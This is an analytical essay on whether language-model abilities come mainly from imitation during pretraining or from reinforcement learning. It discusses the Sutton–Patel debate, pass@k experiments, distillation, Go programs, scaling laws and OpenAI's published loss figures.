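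Sutton uses this point against the foundation claim. Patel had suggested that imitation gives a model a prior, which learning from experience could then improve. Sutton answered that a prior is an initial belief about the truth, so there can't be one where nothing counts as true. This seems too strong, because a base model's guess at a proof can be checked once someone supplies a proof checker, even though nothing in pretraining labelled it right or wrong. Sutton accepts that mathematical problems can supply a goal, but says they are closer to computation or planning, while an agent has to learn about the empirical world from the consequences of its actions.

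He also says that language models predict what a person would say, not what will happen. Taken literally, this is hard to defend, because people write down what happened, as in the doctors' notes and scientific results discussed earlier. Predicting these records well can require a model of what caused the events. A base model trained on conversations also learns to predict both sides, so it has expectations about how a user will reply.

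Patel similarly replied that one can ask a model what the user will probably say next. Sutton answered that the model would not be surprised if the prediction turned out wrong, meaning that it would not change. The model's weights do stay fixed after release, though a surprising reply affects what the model writes later in the same conversation. Sutton's objection here is more about systems that stop learning than about imitation.

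### Learning from experience

Sutton would replace imitation with what he calls the experiential paradigm. In this paradigm, an agent experiences a continuous stream of sensations, actions and rewards, and learns to act to increase the rewards. Its knowledge consists of predictions about the stream, such as what will follow a given action, so it can keep testing them as long as it runs.

The agent he describes has four parts. A policy chooses actions, a perception component tracks the current situation, a value function estimates how well things are going, and a transition model predicts the result of each action.

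The value function lets an agent learn before it reaches a distant goal. Suppose a chess program estimates that it has a 50% chance of winning, then raises the estimate to 70% after capturing a piece. The increase acts as an immediate reward for the moves that led to the capture. This method, temporal-difference learning, is one of Sutton's best-known contributions. He thinks the founder of a start-up learns in the same way over ten years, from signs that success has become more likely.

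Sutton expects learning from one's own actions to matter because of the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. For example, a new employee becomes useful by learning about particular colleagues and clients, which no training data could have covered in advance. Speaking to Sequoia Capital, Sutton and his co-founder Khurram Javed also called synthetic data "a big mistake".

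Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, wrote about this approach in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. In a lecture that year, reported in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), Sutton predicted that people would one day see language models as a "momentary fixation". His October 2026 estimate that they represent about a quarter of intelligence sounds more generous, but it is a judgement, not a measurement.

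Sutton's main evidence is historical. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Language models combine the two, using enormous computing power to absorb what people have written. Sutton expects systems that gather their own data to overtake them. He grants that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful in principle, but says it always has been in practice, perhaps because researchers become attached to it.

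Learning from one's own actions has problems too. Sutton said in the same lecture that most RL algorithms still can't learn continually, and that superintelligent agents would take several decades. He also told Patel that no current method reliably makes a system generalise well from one situation to another. MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned board games and Atari games by RL, needed separate training for each game. Sutton replied that its designers hadn't been trying to build one agent for all of them. Whatever the reason, no system trained only on its own experience has yet shown anything like the breadth of a language model.

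### Whether people learn by imitation

Patel and Sutton disagreed most sharply about children. Patel thinks children begin by imitating the people around them, for instance when they try to make the sounds their mother makes. Sutton thinks infants wave their hands, move their eyes and find out what happens. He said that psychology recognises no basic animal learning process called imitation, only prediction and trial and error. He regards schooling as an exception that shouldn't be the basis for a theory of learning, since squirrels learn about their world without it.

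Patel's best example came from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting seals in the Arctic involves many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat so that it isn't poisonous, and no individual could work them all out alone. Young hunters copy their elders and perhaps make small changes, so the group accumulates this knowledge over many generations. Sutton accepted this account but called such copying a small addition to the learning that people share with other animals.

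Part of the disagreement arises because "imitation" can mean reproducing a result or copying the actions that produce it. A child who hears "milk" knows what the word should sound like, but nobody shows her how to move her tongue, so she imitates the sound and learns the movements by trying. Many young songbirds similarly memorise an adult's song and then practise until their own matches it. Sutton is right that such learners get no examples of the actions themselves, but he is wrong if he means that copying others plays no basic part in how animals learn.

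A language model has an easier task because its training data contains exactly the kind of output it has to produce, tokens. Infants' lack of direct examples is therefore a poor reason to doubt imitation of text, though it may be a better reason to doubt imitation as a way to learn physical skills.

The two men also wanted to explain different things. Sutton said that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, with language as a thin layer on top. Patel wanted to explain why humans, unlike any other animal, can go to the moon and make semiconductors. Patel's question is more relevant to general cognitive capability. Language models can do mathematics that no squirrel could but still lack the continual learning that every mammal has, so continual learning evidently doesn't have to develop before mathematical ability.

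### Patel's replies

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel argues that imitation and RL are not separate kinds of learning, because imitation is RL with an episode one token long. The model guesses the next token and gets a reward based on how good the guess was.

The comparison is partly right. Suppose the model gives the recorded token a probability of p, and earns a reward of 1 for guessing it and 0 otherwise. Its average reward is p, so RL changes the weights in the direction that increases p:

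∇p = p · ∇log p

If a model is rewarded only for producing the correct token, which it does with probability p, reinforcement learning follows the gradient ∇p. Training on the log loss follows ∇log p, which points in the same direction but is larger by a factor of 1/p. If p is 0.001, the imitation gradient is a thousand times larger. A reinforcement learner would guess wrong 999 times in 1,000 and learn little from each failure, while an imitator sees the correct token every time.

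The two methods also favour different predictions. In the earlier example, where 60% of writers put "cold" and 40% put "soft", a model earns the most reward by always guessing "cold", whereas its log loss is lowest when its probabilities match the writers' proportions. Making the reward equal to the log of the probability that the model gave the recorded token would remove this difference. But the reward would then not depend on which token the model chose, so there would be no trial and error.

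The length of the episode matters more, because a one-token episode ends before the model's choice can have any consequences, and the next episode starts from what the human wrote. The model therefore never encounters the results of its own actions during this training, which is the problem in both the T² bound and Sutton's objection. Patel's comparison shows that imitation is easy to combine with training on the model's own actions, but not that it can replace such training.

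Patel doesn't think a system must learn from its own actions. He accepts that the recorded token is only what a person said, but asks whether learning to predict it helps a model learn from real results later. He borrows Ilya Sutskever's comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuel. Fossil fuel is limited, but civilisation could not have gone straight from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels.

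Patel also interprets the history of Go differently. AlphaZero, which used no human games, was better than AlphaGo, but it also used much more computing power, and AlphaGo was already superhuman. He thinks the human games did no harm and stopped helping much only at a large enough scale. That is enough to defend the foundation claim, which doesn't require imitation to be the best possible start.

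Patel concedes to Sutton that language models need far too much data, depend on a limited supply of human text and can't learn on the job. Even their RL takes place in environments that people designed to teach particular skills. A reward given only at the end of an attempt carries about one bit of information, even if the attempt runs to tens of thousands of tokens.

Sutton's answer to that last problem brings the two positions closer. He says an agent should learn its transition model from everything it observes, not mainly from reward, by predicting what will happen and comparing the prediction with the result. Pretraining also works by prediction, but on records of what people did and saw. Patel expects language models to reach human-level general intelligence first, and then to build successors that learn the way Sutton describes.

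## What reinforcement learning adds to an imitation-trained model

Reinforcement learning (RL) makes language models much better at mathematics and programming. Both the elicitation claim and the foundation claim predict this improvement, so the most important evidence is about whether RL lets a model solve problems that its base model could not.

### How a model learns from checked answers

Most recent reasoning models learned by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which needs problems whose answers a program can check. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists compilers, software tests and proof checkers among the possible checkers. In the usual scoring, as described by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, each attempt at a problem earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if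 it is wrong, and the update then favours the successful attempts.

A popular version called GRPO compares each attempt with the others in its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all attempts at that problem. The advantage Aᵢ sets the direction and strength of the update. If two of eight attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. All the tokens in an attempt share its advantage, whether or not they helped, so the model needs many attempts to learn which steps matter.

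If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the model then learns nothing from the problem. A group of eight attempts contains a success less than 1% of the time if the model solves the problem once in 1,000 tries, and 57% of the time if it solves it once in ten. RL therefore works mainly on problems that the model already solves sometimes, which is a good reason to expect it to elicit abilities the model already has. But practice on easier problems may enable the model to start solving harder ones.

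### GPT-4o and o3

Pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage, so comparing models with the same loss but different amounts of RL helps show what RL adds. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Lorica attributes much of the difference to RL. The scores come from an article by Anthropic's chief science officer. A Japanese summary of that article, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists two more OpenAI models.

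| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models, but OpenAI did not train it to reason at length, and it scored below both o1 and o3. It scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, while o3 gained 22 points with almost no change in loss.

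The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of reward. GPT-4o also went through some RL, based on people's preferences, and part of o3's lead comes from the extra computing power it uses to write far more reasoning before it answers. The scores also can't show whether GPT-4o's base model would have solved the same problems with more tries. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), the source of these figures, describes the RL stage as teaching models to solve science problems and write code, whereas Pachocki describes it as harnessing what pretraining produced.

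Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* reports that o1 did far better than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, on hard science questions and competition mathematics without much more training compute. This weakly supports Pachocki's view, because a large gain from a short stage of training is easier to explain if the model already had most of the ability. For o3, however, OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* reports another tenfold increase in RL compute.

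### Giving the base model more tries

Researchers test the elicitation claim more directly by giving the base model many attempts. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If it solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts will solve it at least once in 256 attempts about 99% of the time. Its pass@1 on that problem is 2%, which looks like near-total failure even though the model can evidently produce the solution.

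Pass@k is the average chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. Reinforcement learning (RL) can raise it at small k while lowering it at large k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and RL raises that rate to 90% on the first problem but lowers it to zero on the second. Pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from 99% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in most of their experiments, which covered mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. In one, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 competition mathematics problems, then tested it on those problems and on 821 new ones.

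| RL steps | Practised problems, pass@1 | Practised problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After reinforcement learning, the model was nearly three times as likely to solve a new problem on the first try, but with 256 tries at each, it solved fewer new problems than before. The last 300 training steps mostly improved its score on the problems it had practised.

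The gap between base and RL-trained models was larger on other tests. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its RL-trained version when both had 128 tries at each. On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23, including all 19 that an RL-trained version solved.

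Lucky guesses could explain some of this. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model wrote at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge. They also found the same crossover in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests.

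RL seems to lose solutions by making the model's attempts more alike. When the researchers raised the RL-trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, it solved a few more problems when given many attempts, but still fewer than the base model.

These results support the elicitation claim for modest amounts of RL on small models, though the researchers left open whether much more RL would change the outcome. Pass@k is also a generous measure of ability, because someone still has to recognise the right answer among 256 attempts. A program can do that for a sum or for software, but with research ideas, recognising the good attempt may take most of the effort.

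### Small changes to an answer

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), a team including Meituan researchers, looked for the places in an answer where RL makes the difference. Training Qwen3-4B-Base with RL raised its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The team then had the base model write the answers, but used the RL-trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. This replaced about 4% of tokens and raised the base model's score to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from RL.

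The RL-trained model usually began its answers with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its score to 13.2%, which accounted for much of the improvement. Rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce the rest. A mixture of the two models gained most of the RL-trained model's reliability while losing less of the base model's variety. With 256 tries, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the RL-trained model alone.

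A single opening word, "Alright", can recover a third of the gain, which is strong evidence of elicitation because the word carries no mathematics. The other replacements are harder to interpret. The mixture's answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4% is about 250 choices, which could contain a lot of guidance. A weak chess player would also play much better with a grandmaster's advice on a few moves in each game, but we wouldn't say that the player already knew those moves.

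In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 publicly released RL models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to the models they had started from. Yang divided each gain in pass@1, the accuracy on a single try, into three parts. Finishing is the gain from reaching an answer before the token limit more often. Reliability is the gain from being right more often after finishing. Reach is the gain on problems that the starting model finished in all eight tries but always got wrong, minus the loss on problems that the RL model finished in all eight tries but always got wrong. On physics, at the token limits used in training, the average gain was about 4.6 percentage points, of which 1.7 came from finishing, 2.6 from reliability and 0.3 from reach.

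Reach never exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four problem sets. This result is quite strong because eight failures are a low bar for calling a problem out of reach. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only an RL model had solved, and just 3.5% of those successes held up when Yang sampled new answers or read the old ones.

However, all 20 models started from versions that had already learned to write long chains of thought, most of them by copying a stronger model. Yang's figures do not include whatever RL contributed to that stronger model.

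### Gains beyond the base model

Other experiments have found that RL does extend what a model can solve. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer than usual, on a mixture that included mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. They reported that it solved some problems that the starting model could not solve in any number of attempts. The effect was greatest where the starting model was weak. Yang's study includes a later version, ProRL v2. When its answers to physics problems were held to the training limit of about 8,000 tokens, the whole gain came from finishing within that limit. The two results are compatible if the new abilities were in subjects such as puzzles and did not carry over to physics.

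*AuXSpec* (2026) provides a clearer case. It trained a model with 27 billion parameters to turn a description of a program into conditions that a computer can check. With 256 tries at each of 300 problems, the model solved 85.7% before RL and 96.3% after it. The RL-trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't, and missed one that the starting model solved. A 1% chance of success on each try would have given the starting model a 92% chance of solving a problem within 256 tries, so its chance per try on most of those 33 was probably much lower. The gap between the two models was still narrowing, from 13.0 percentage points at 128 tries to 10.6 at 256. The starting model had also been fine-tuned, which may have stopped it from finding some solutions that the original base model could find.

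*KARL* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that search for information over many steps. Each round of RL improved the agents' best score at every number of attempts, and they solved prompts on which they had always failed. Yue and colleagues had suggested that such repeated interaction might help RL achieve more. A model that answers in a single step can only recombine what it knows, whereas a search agent sees new documents and can learn which searches find useful information.

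Rewards that give partial credit can also help. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to teach a 1.7-billion-parameter model to produce a particular film quotation, which it initially produced about 0.5% of the time. RL failed when only an exact match earned a reward. When the reward also gave partial credit for coming close, the success rate rose to nearly 50%. The paper presents this as learning beyond pass@k, but a model with a 0.5% success rate already has a 72% chance of producing the quotation at least once in 256 tries. The experiment shows that partial credit can help RL make a rare behaviour much more frequent, but not whether it can help RL create a new one.

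Cai and colleagues tried to deal with groups of attempts that all failed by adding a little imitation. In each of three rounds, they found 20 problems that a model could barely solve or narrowly failed to solve, trained it on a teacher's written solutions, and then applied RL. Across five models and three sets of mathematics problems, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The gain depended on the teacher's solutions, so RL didn't create an ability by itself. But solutions to a few dozen problems are unlikely to teach much mathematics. The models may already have had abilities that even 256 tries did not reveal. If so, pass@k underestimates what light training can draw out.

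In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the dispute has no single answer because the result depends on the base model. If the model sometimes produces whole solutions, RL makes them more frequent. If it can carry out every step but almost never puts them all together, the difficulty is combining them. If it lacks some of the steps, it has to learn them. Qu's evidence comes from artificial tasks and three small models, but the distinction fits Byrnes's 20-step problem. In that case, RL would never have a complete success to reinforce, but the model could practise on two-step problems and then on longer ones.

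Combining known steps differs somewhat from drawing out an existing ability, since the base model would effectively never solve the whole problem. *AuXSpec* and *KARL* also report successes that the starting models did not achieve in the attempts they were given. The elicitation claim therefore describes many short RL runs in mathematics well but looks too strong as a general rule. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) similarly argues that reward creates abilities only as part of a larger system that also includes search, interaction or new information. That is still enough for the foundation claim, which does not require reward to create abilities alone.

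### Copying reasoning that came from reward

Many small reasoning models never go through reinforcement learning (RL). DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, learned to reason through RL, and its developers then trained smaller models to predict the chains of thought it wrote. This method, called distillation, trains a model to imitate behaviour that another model learned through RL.

Yue and colleagues compared a distilled model with 7 billion parameters to the mathematics model it had started from. The distilled model solved more problems at every number of attempts per problem (k), and its lead was still clear at the largest k. A version of the same starting model trained with reinforcement learning led when k was small but lost its lead as k increased. In this comparison, only imitation extended the range of problems the model could solve.

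This result counts against the idea that next-token prediction is too weak to teach reasoning. A model can apparently learn a lot by imitation when the data includes the reasoning itself, which human authors mostly leave out. However, the result does not support the strict claim, because the copied reasoning would not have existed without RL.

The implications of distillation for the elicitation claim are less clear. The small model did not have the ability beforehand, so training must have supplied it. But R1 itself was trained from a much larger base model. If that base model could already produce such reasoning occasionally, then the ability came from imitation, RL drew it out, and distillation passed it on. To find out, researchers would have to give R1's base model many attempts at the same problems, and Yue and colleagues tested no model with more than 32 billion parameters.

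Earlier attempts to copy stronger models had disappointing results. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. The models learned ChatGPT's confident style, and human raters thought their answers were about as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge and problem-solving, the models improved little except on tasks that the copied answers covered well.

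The difference is most likely due to what the models copied. ChatGPT's answers in 2023 usually gave a conclusion with a short explanation, and a small model could match their tone without being able to work out the conclusion. R1's chains of thought contain the intermediate steps, including checks and changes of approach, and each step is easier to predict from the previous ones than the conclusion is from the question. The newer tests also focused on mathematics, which depends more on reasoning than on factual knowledge, and a small model can store few facts.

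A model can also learn by imitating its own output. In a method called STaR, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes as a forerunner of today's training, a model writes reasoning for many problems and then trains on the attempts that reached the right answer. The loss is the usual imitation loss, but a checker selects the training text. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, this is close to the RL update described above without the penalty for failures. STaR therefore falls outside the strict claim, even though no reward appears in its formula.

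### Go without human games

The main argument for giving up imitation altogether comes from computer Go. AlphaGo, which first learned from human games, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A year later its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. AlphaZero later applied the same approach to chess and shogi.

AlphaGo Zero improved by searching. Before each move, it explored many possible continuations, which usually led to a better move than its network would have chosen without searching. Training then made the network more likely to choose the moves that the search had selected, and better at predicting the winner. The stronger network made the next search stronger too. The program was in a sense imitating an improved version of itself, and its improvement was not limited by the level of human play.

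*General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025), a position paper, likens today's language models to AlphaGo. It argues that most human text is "passive" data, which gives the result of reasoning but not the steps. A model trained only on lines like "3 × 4 = 12" can memorise the answers or learn superficial patterns. It is more likely to learn to multiply from lines like "3 × 4 = 4 + (4 + 4) = 12". Reinforcement learning can produce many such steps, because a model that writes them gets more answers right.

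Yue and colleagues think RL for language models needs the prior from pretraining, because a model chooses each token from many thousands, while a Go player chooses each move from at most 361. But the prior can also hold a model back. Attempts that depart far from it are mostly nonsense, so RL trains the model to avoid them.

Han and colleagues accept that RL from scratch in ordinary language is infeasible. They propose starting with artificial tasks that use only a few tokens, so that a model can learn basic patterns of reasoning from rewards, and then enlarging the vocabulary in stages. The reasoning network would process only a short stretch of text at a time and look up facts in a separate memory. If this worked, it would undermine the foundation claim's assumption that imitation is a good place to start. No system built this way has yet come near the general ability of models first trained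 on human text.

### Tests in unusual programming languages

Han and colleagues gave pretrained models very simple tasks in two obscure programming languages to show that the models reason poorly about unfamiliar material. One language, usually written Brainf**k, has only eight commands. Programs in the other, Befunge, run along paths on a two-dimensional grid. The prompt included all the rules and some worked examples.

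The models were given programming tasks that would have been easy for them in Python. In Brainf**k, they had to write programs that print two-letter words, copy five characters and sort five items. GPT-4o never managed to copy or sort, and printed the right word 13% of the time after seeing ten examples. In Befunge, given the same number of examples, the models scored between 72% and 100% on printing words, but almost never wrote a program that computed factorials or Fibonacci numbers.

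The exception was o1, which copied correctly 95% of the time in Brainf**k and printed the right word 65% of the time. It had about the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o, so the difference must have come largely from its later training and the longer reasoning it allowed. This counts against the argument that pretraining traps a model in poor habits of reasoning, since RL after ordinary pretraining removed much of the weakness. o1 still sorted correctly only 1% of the time, but sorting in a language with eight commands is laborious for people too, and a fair comparison with people would need scores from programmers who had just read the same rules.

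The newest model in these tests dates from 2024. Models of late 2026 complete software projects that take a person a working week, so the old scores are a poor guide to their abilities, and they could probably do simple tasks like these. New tests in languages that were not in the training data are needed to answer the broader question of whether a model learns an unfamiliar language as readily as its skill in familiar ones would suggest.

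### Whether gains from reward will last

The foundation claim could still fail, even though RL creates some new abilities, if returns from RL run out early. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord argues from OpenAI's published results that these returns diminish quickly. Developers typically need 10,000 times as much RL training compute to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much compute when it answers. Ord thinks such increases were possible only because RL training started with very little compute, and that they will soon become impractical.

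RL has kept contributing so far, although other things have improved too. Ivanov estimates that 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, gained 6.9 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index after allowing for differences in their base models' loss. The best such models gained 13.3 points a year in total. The 6.9-point estimate includes every improvement outside pretraining loss, including better fine-tuning data and longer reasoning, so it is an upper limit on what RL added.

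The timing of progress also suggests that RL matters. The AI writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, observes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Both changes may reflect the companies adopting large-scale RL at different times. A single doubling in each company's rate of improvement would fit a new source of gains better than continual acceleration.

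Most of the measured gains are in subjects with checkable answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other work. In Patel's discussion *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, describes how the present approach could fall short if models became extremely good at everything developers turned into a training environment, but a gap persisted between those environments and the real world. Millidge considers this unlikely because RL already produces some improvement outside the tasks that models practise. The foundation claim depends on that improvement extending to work such as research, where no program can check most of what matters.

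## How better prediction turns into ability

Pretraining can improve a model at tasks that no developer chose, because the text contains examples of them, whereas reinforcement learning mostly improves it at tasks that developers have turned into training environments. For example, a web page may give a sentence in English and then in French, and a forum thread may contain a broken program, a complaint about it and a corrected version. To predict the French sentence or the corrected program well, a model has to get better at translation or debugging. Lowering the loss on a broad enough collection of text should therefore improve the model at many tasks at once.

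Some of those tasks are less novel than they look. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) examines how much standard tests differ from pretraining text, and cites earlier work in which models did better on tests whose vocabulary was common in that text. A model may therefore score well on a test it wasn't trained for because it has had a lot of practice on similar material. This makes such scores a weaker guide to how models will do on unfamiliar work, though it isn't an objection to imitation as a way of learning.

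The average loss is also a poor guide to where a model has improved. Suppose the loss on a collection of code falls by 0.15 per token, and the whole improvement comes from the hardest 5% of tokens. The loss on those tokens has fallen by 3 on average, so the model typically gives the right token about 20 times the probability it gave before. The model has become much more capable if those tokens are the points where a programmer had to make a difficult decision, but not if they are mostly unusual variable names.

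### Scaling laws for loss

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to its size and the amount of text it trained on. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind fitted a well-known one to more than 400 training runs:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the estimated loss of an unlimited network trained on unlimited text. It is above zero because what people write next is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from using a finite network, and the third is the extra loss from training on finite text.

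DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Training compute grows roughly with N × D, so ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text require 100 times as much compute. This lowers the loss to 1.81. A further hundredfold increase in compute lowers it to 1.75, which is half as large an improvement.

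The constants hold only for one type of network, one collection of text and one tokenizer. Better designs and better text change them, and they have changed a lot recently. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). His colleague Kaplan considers loss a much better guide to a model's ability than the computing power used to train it, because methods have improved so quickly.

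### From loss to test scores

Scores on individual tests have been much harder to forecast than loss, partly because of how evaluators calculate them. An evaluator usually marks a multiple-choice question right if the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than any other listed answer. A small model might give the correct answer a probability of 0.02 and the most tempting wrong answer 0.03. If a larger model gives them 0.06 and 0.09, its loss on the correct answer falls from 3.9 to 2.8, but it still gets the question wrong. A model that gives them 0.04 and 0.03 gets the question right, even though its loss falls only to 3.2.

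The score therefore depends on the probabilities of a few specific wrong answers, which the loss on the correct answer doesn't determine. A 2024 study of five model families on twelve benchmarks found that each step in the calculation, from raw probabilities to a mark of right or wrong, further weakened the statistical relationship.

Some abilities also seemed to appear suddenly. On certain tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, and then improved steadily. Other experiments from that period found the same threshold for several such tasks, and found that models with the same loss performed about equally well regardless of their size or how much text they had trained on. This is good evidence that better prediction itself brings ability, at least for base models trained in similar ways.

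By December 2025, researchers had found a more regular pattern. If the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed, a simple power law fits the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests:

−ln(accuracy) = a / Cᵇ

where C is training compute and a and b are constants for each test. Take a test on which a tenfold increase in compute halves the left-hand side. If a model starts with an accuracy of 0.01%, successive tenfold increases raise it to 1%, 10%, 32%, 56% and 75%. Someone testing the first two models on 100 questions would probably see one right answer at most, and might conclude that the ability appeared from nowhere in the third. The underlying improvement was smooth all along.

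Forecasters had usually worked in two stages, predicting the loss from compute and then the score from the loss, so errors in the first stage carried over into the second. Fitting accuracy directly to compute gave better forecasts for larger models. The largest model in these experiments had 17 billion parameters and was trained on 350 billion tokens, far below the leading models of 2026. Researchers have also forecast pass@k on problems with open-ended answers, for example from the probability that a model gives to a correct worked solution, which depends directly on how well the model imitates a good solver.

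Individual models can behave erratically even when the trend across models is smooth. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* tracked models during training and found that they suddenly switched between copying familiar patterns and doing something more like reasoning. On a test called "answer+1", the 32-billion-parameter model OLMo3 scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Each switch happened with less than 1% more training, so the average loss can hardly have changed. The model evidently had the ability throughout but did not always use it, which fits the elicitation claim. Testing a base model at a single point in training may therefore badly understate what it has learned.

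### OpenAI's figures on unseen code

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models on code from its own software. It chose this code because models trained on the whole web have often seen public test questions, or close variants, so a better score on those questions may reflect memory. According to a summary on the site of Weights & Biases, which makes tools for AI developers, OpenAI had already used its own unpublished code to assess GPT-4.5, and had kept that code out of the training data.

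overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main figures, and 机器之心 gives more exact values for some models. The losses use natural logs, as Raschka explains, so perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 2.40 |
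| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | about 0.732 | 2.08 |

On this code, GPT-3.5 had a perplexity of 2.7, meaning that it was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra had a perplexity of 2.1. These correspond to losses of 1.43 and 1.10 bits per token. Both perplexities are low because much of any program is predictable, such as closing brackets and names that have already appeared. Over a program of 1,000 tokens, the difference of 0.33 bits per token adds up to about 330 bits, so GPT-6.2 Astra gives the whole program roughly 10¹⁰⁰ times the probability that GPT-3.5 does.

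Pachocki reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The LessWrong user gw infers, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), that this was GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model built on the same pretraining run. If a model with low loss on software also gains new ability in mathematics, what it learned was not specific to software. But the model was also trained with RL, and mathematics is one of the subjects RL suits best, so the result doesn't show what the lower loss contributed.

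Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not say which abilities. Forecasts from loss generally have this weakness, because a developer can estimate how well its next model will predict text without knowing what the model will be able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

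### The change of pace in 2026

Cotra and Denain, writing for METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the earlier rate, compared with just under one at the later rate. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

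Under an ordinary scaling law, if a developer multiplies its computing power by the same factor every year and changes nothing else, the loss should fall by less each year. For the loss to keep falling by more each year, the developer would need better methods, better data, or much faster growth in computing power.

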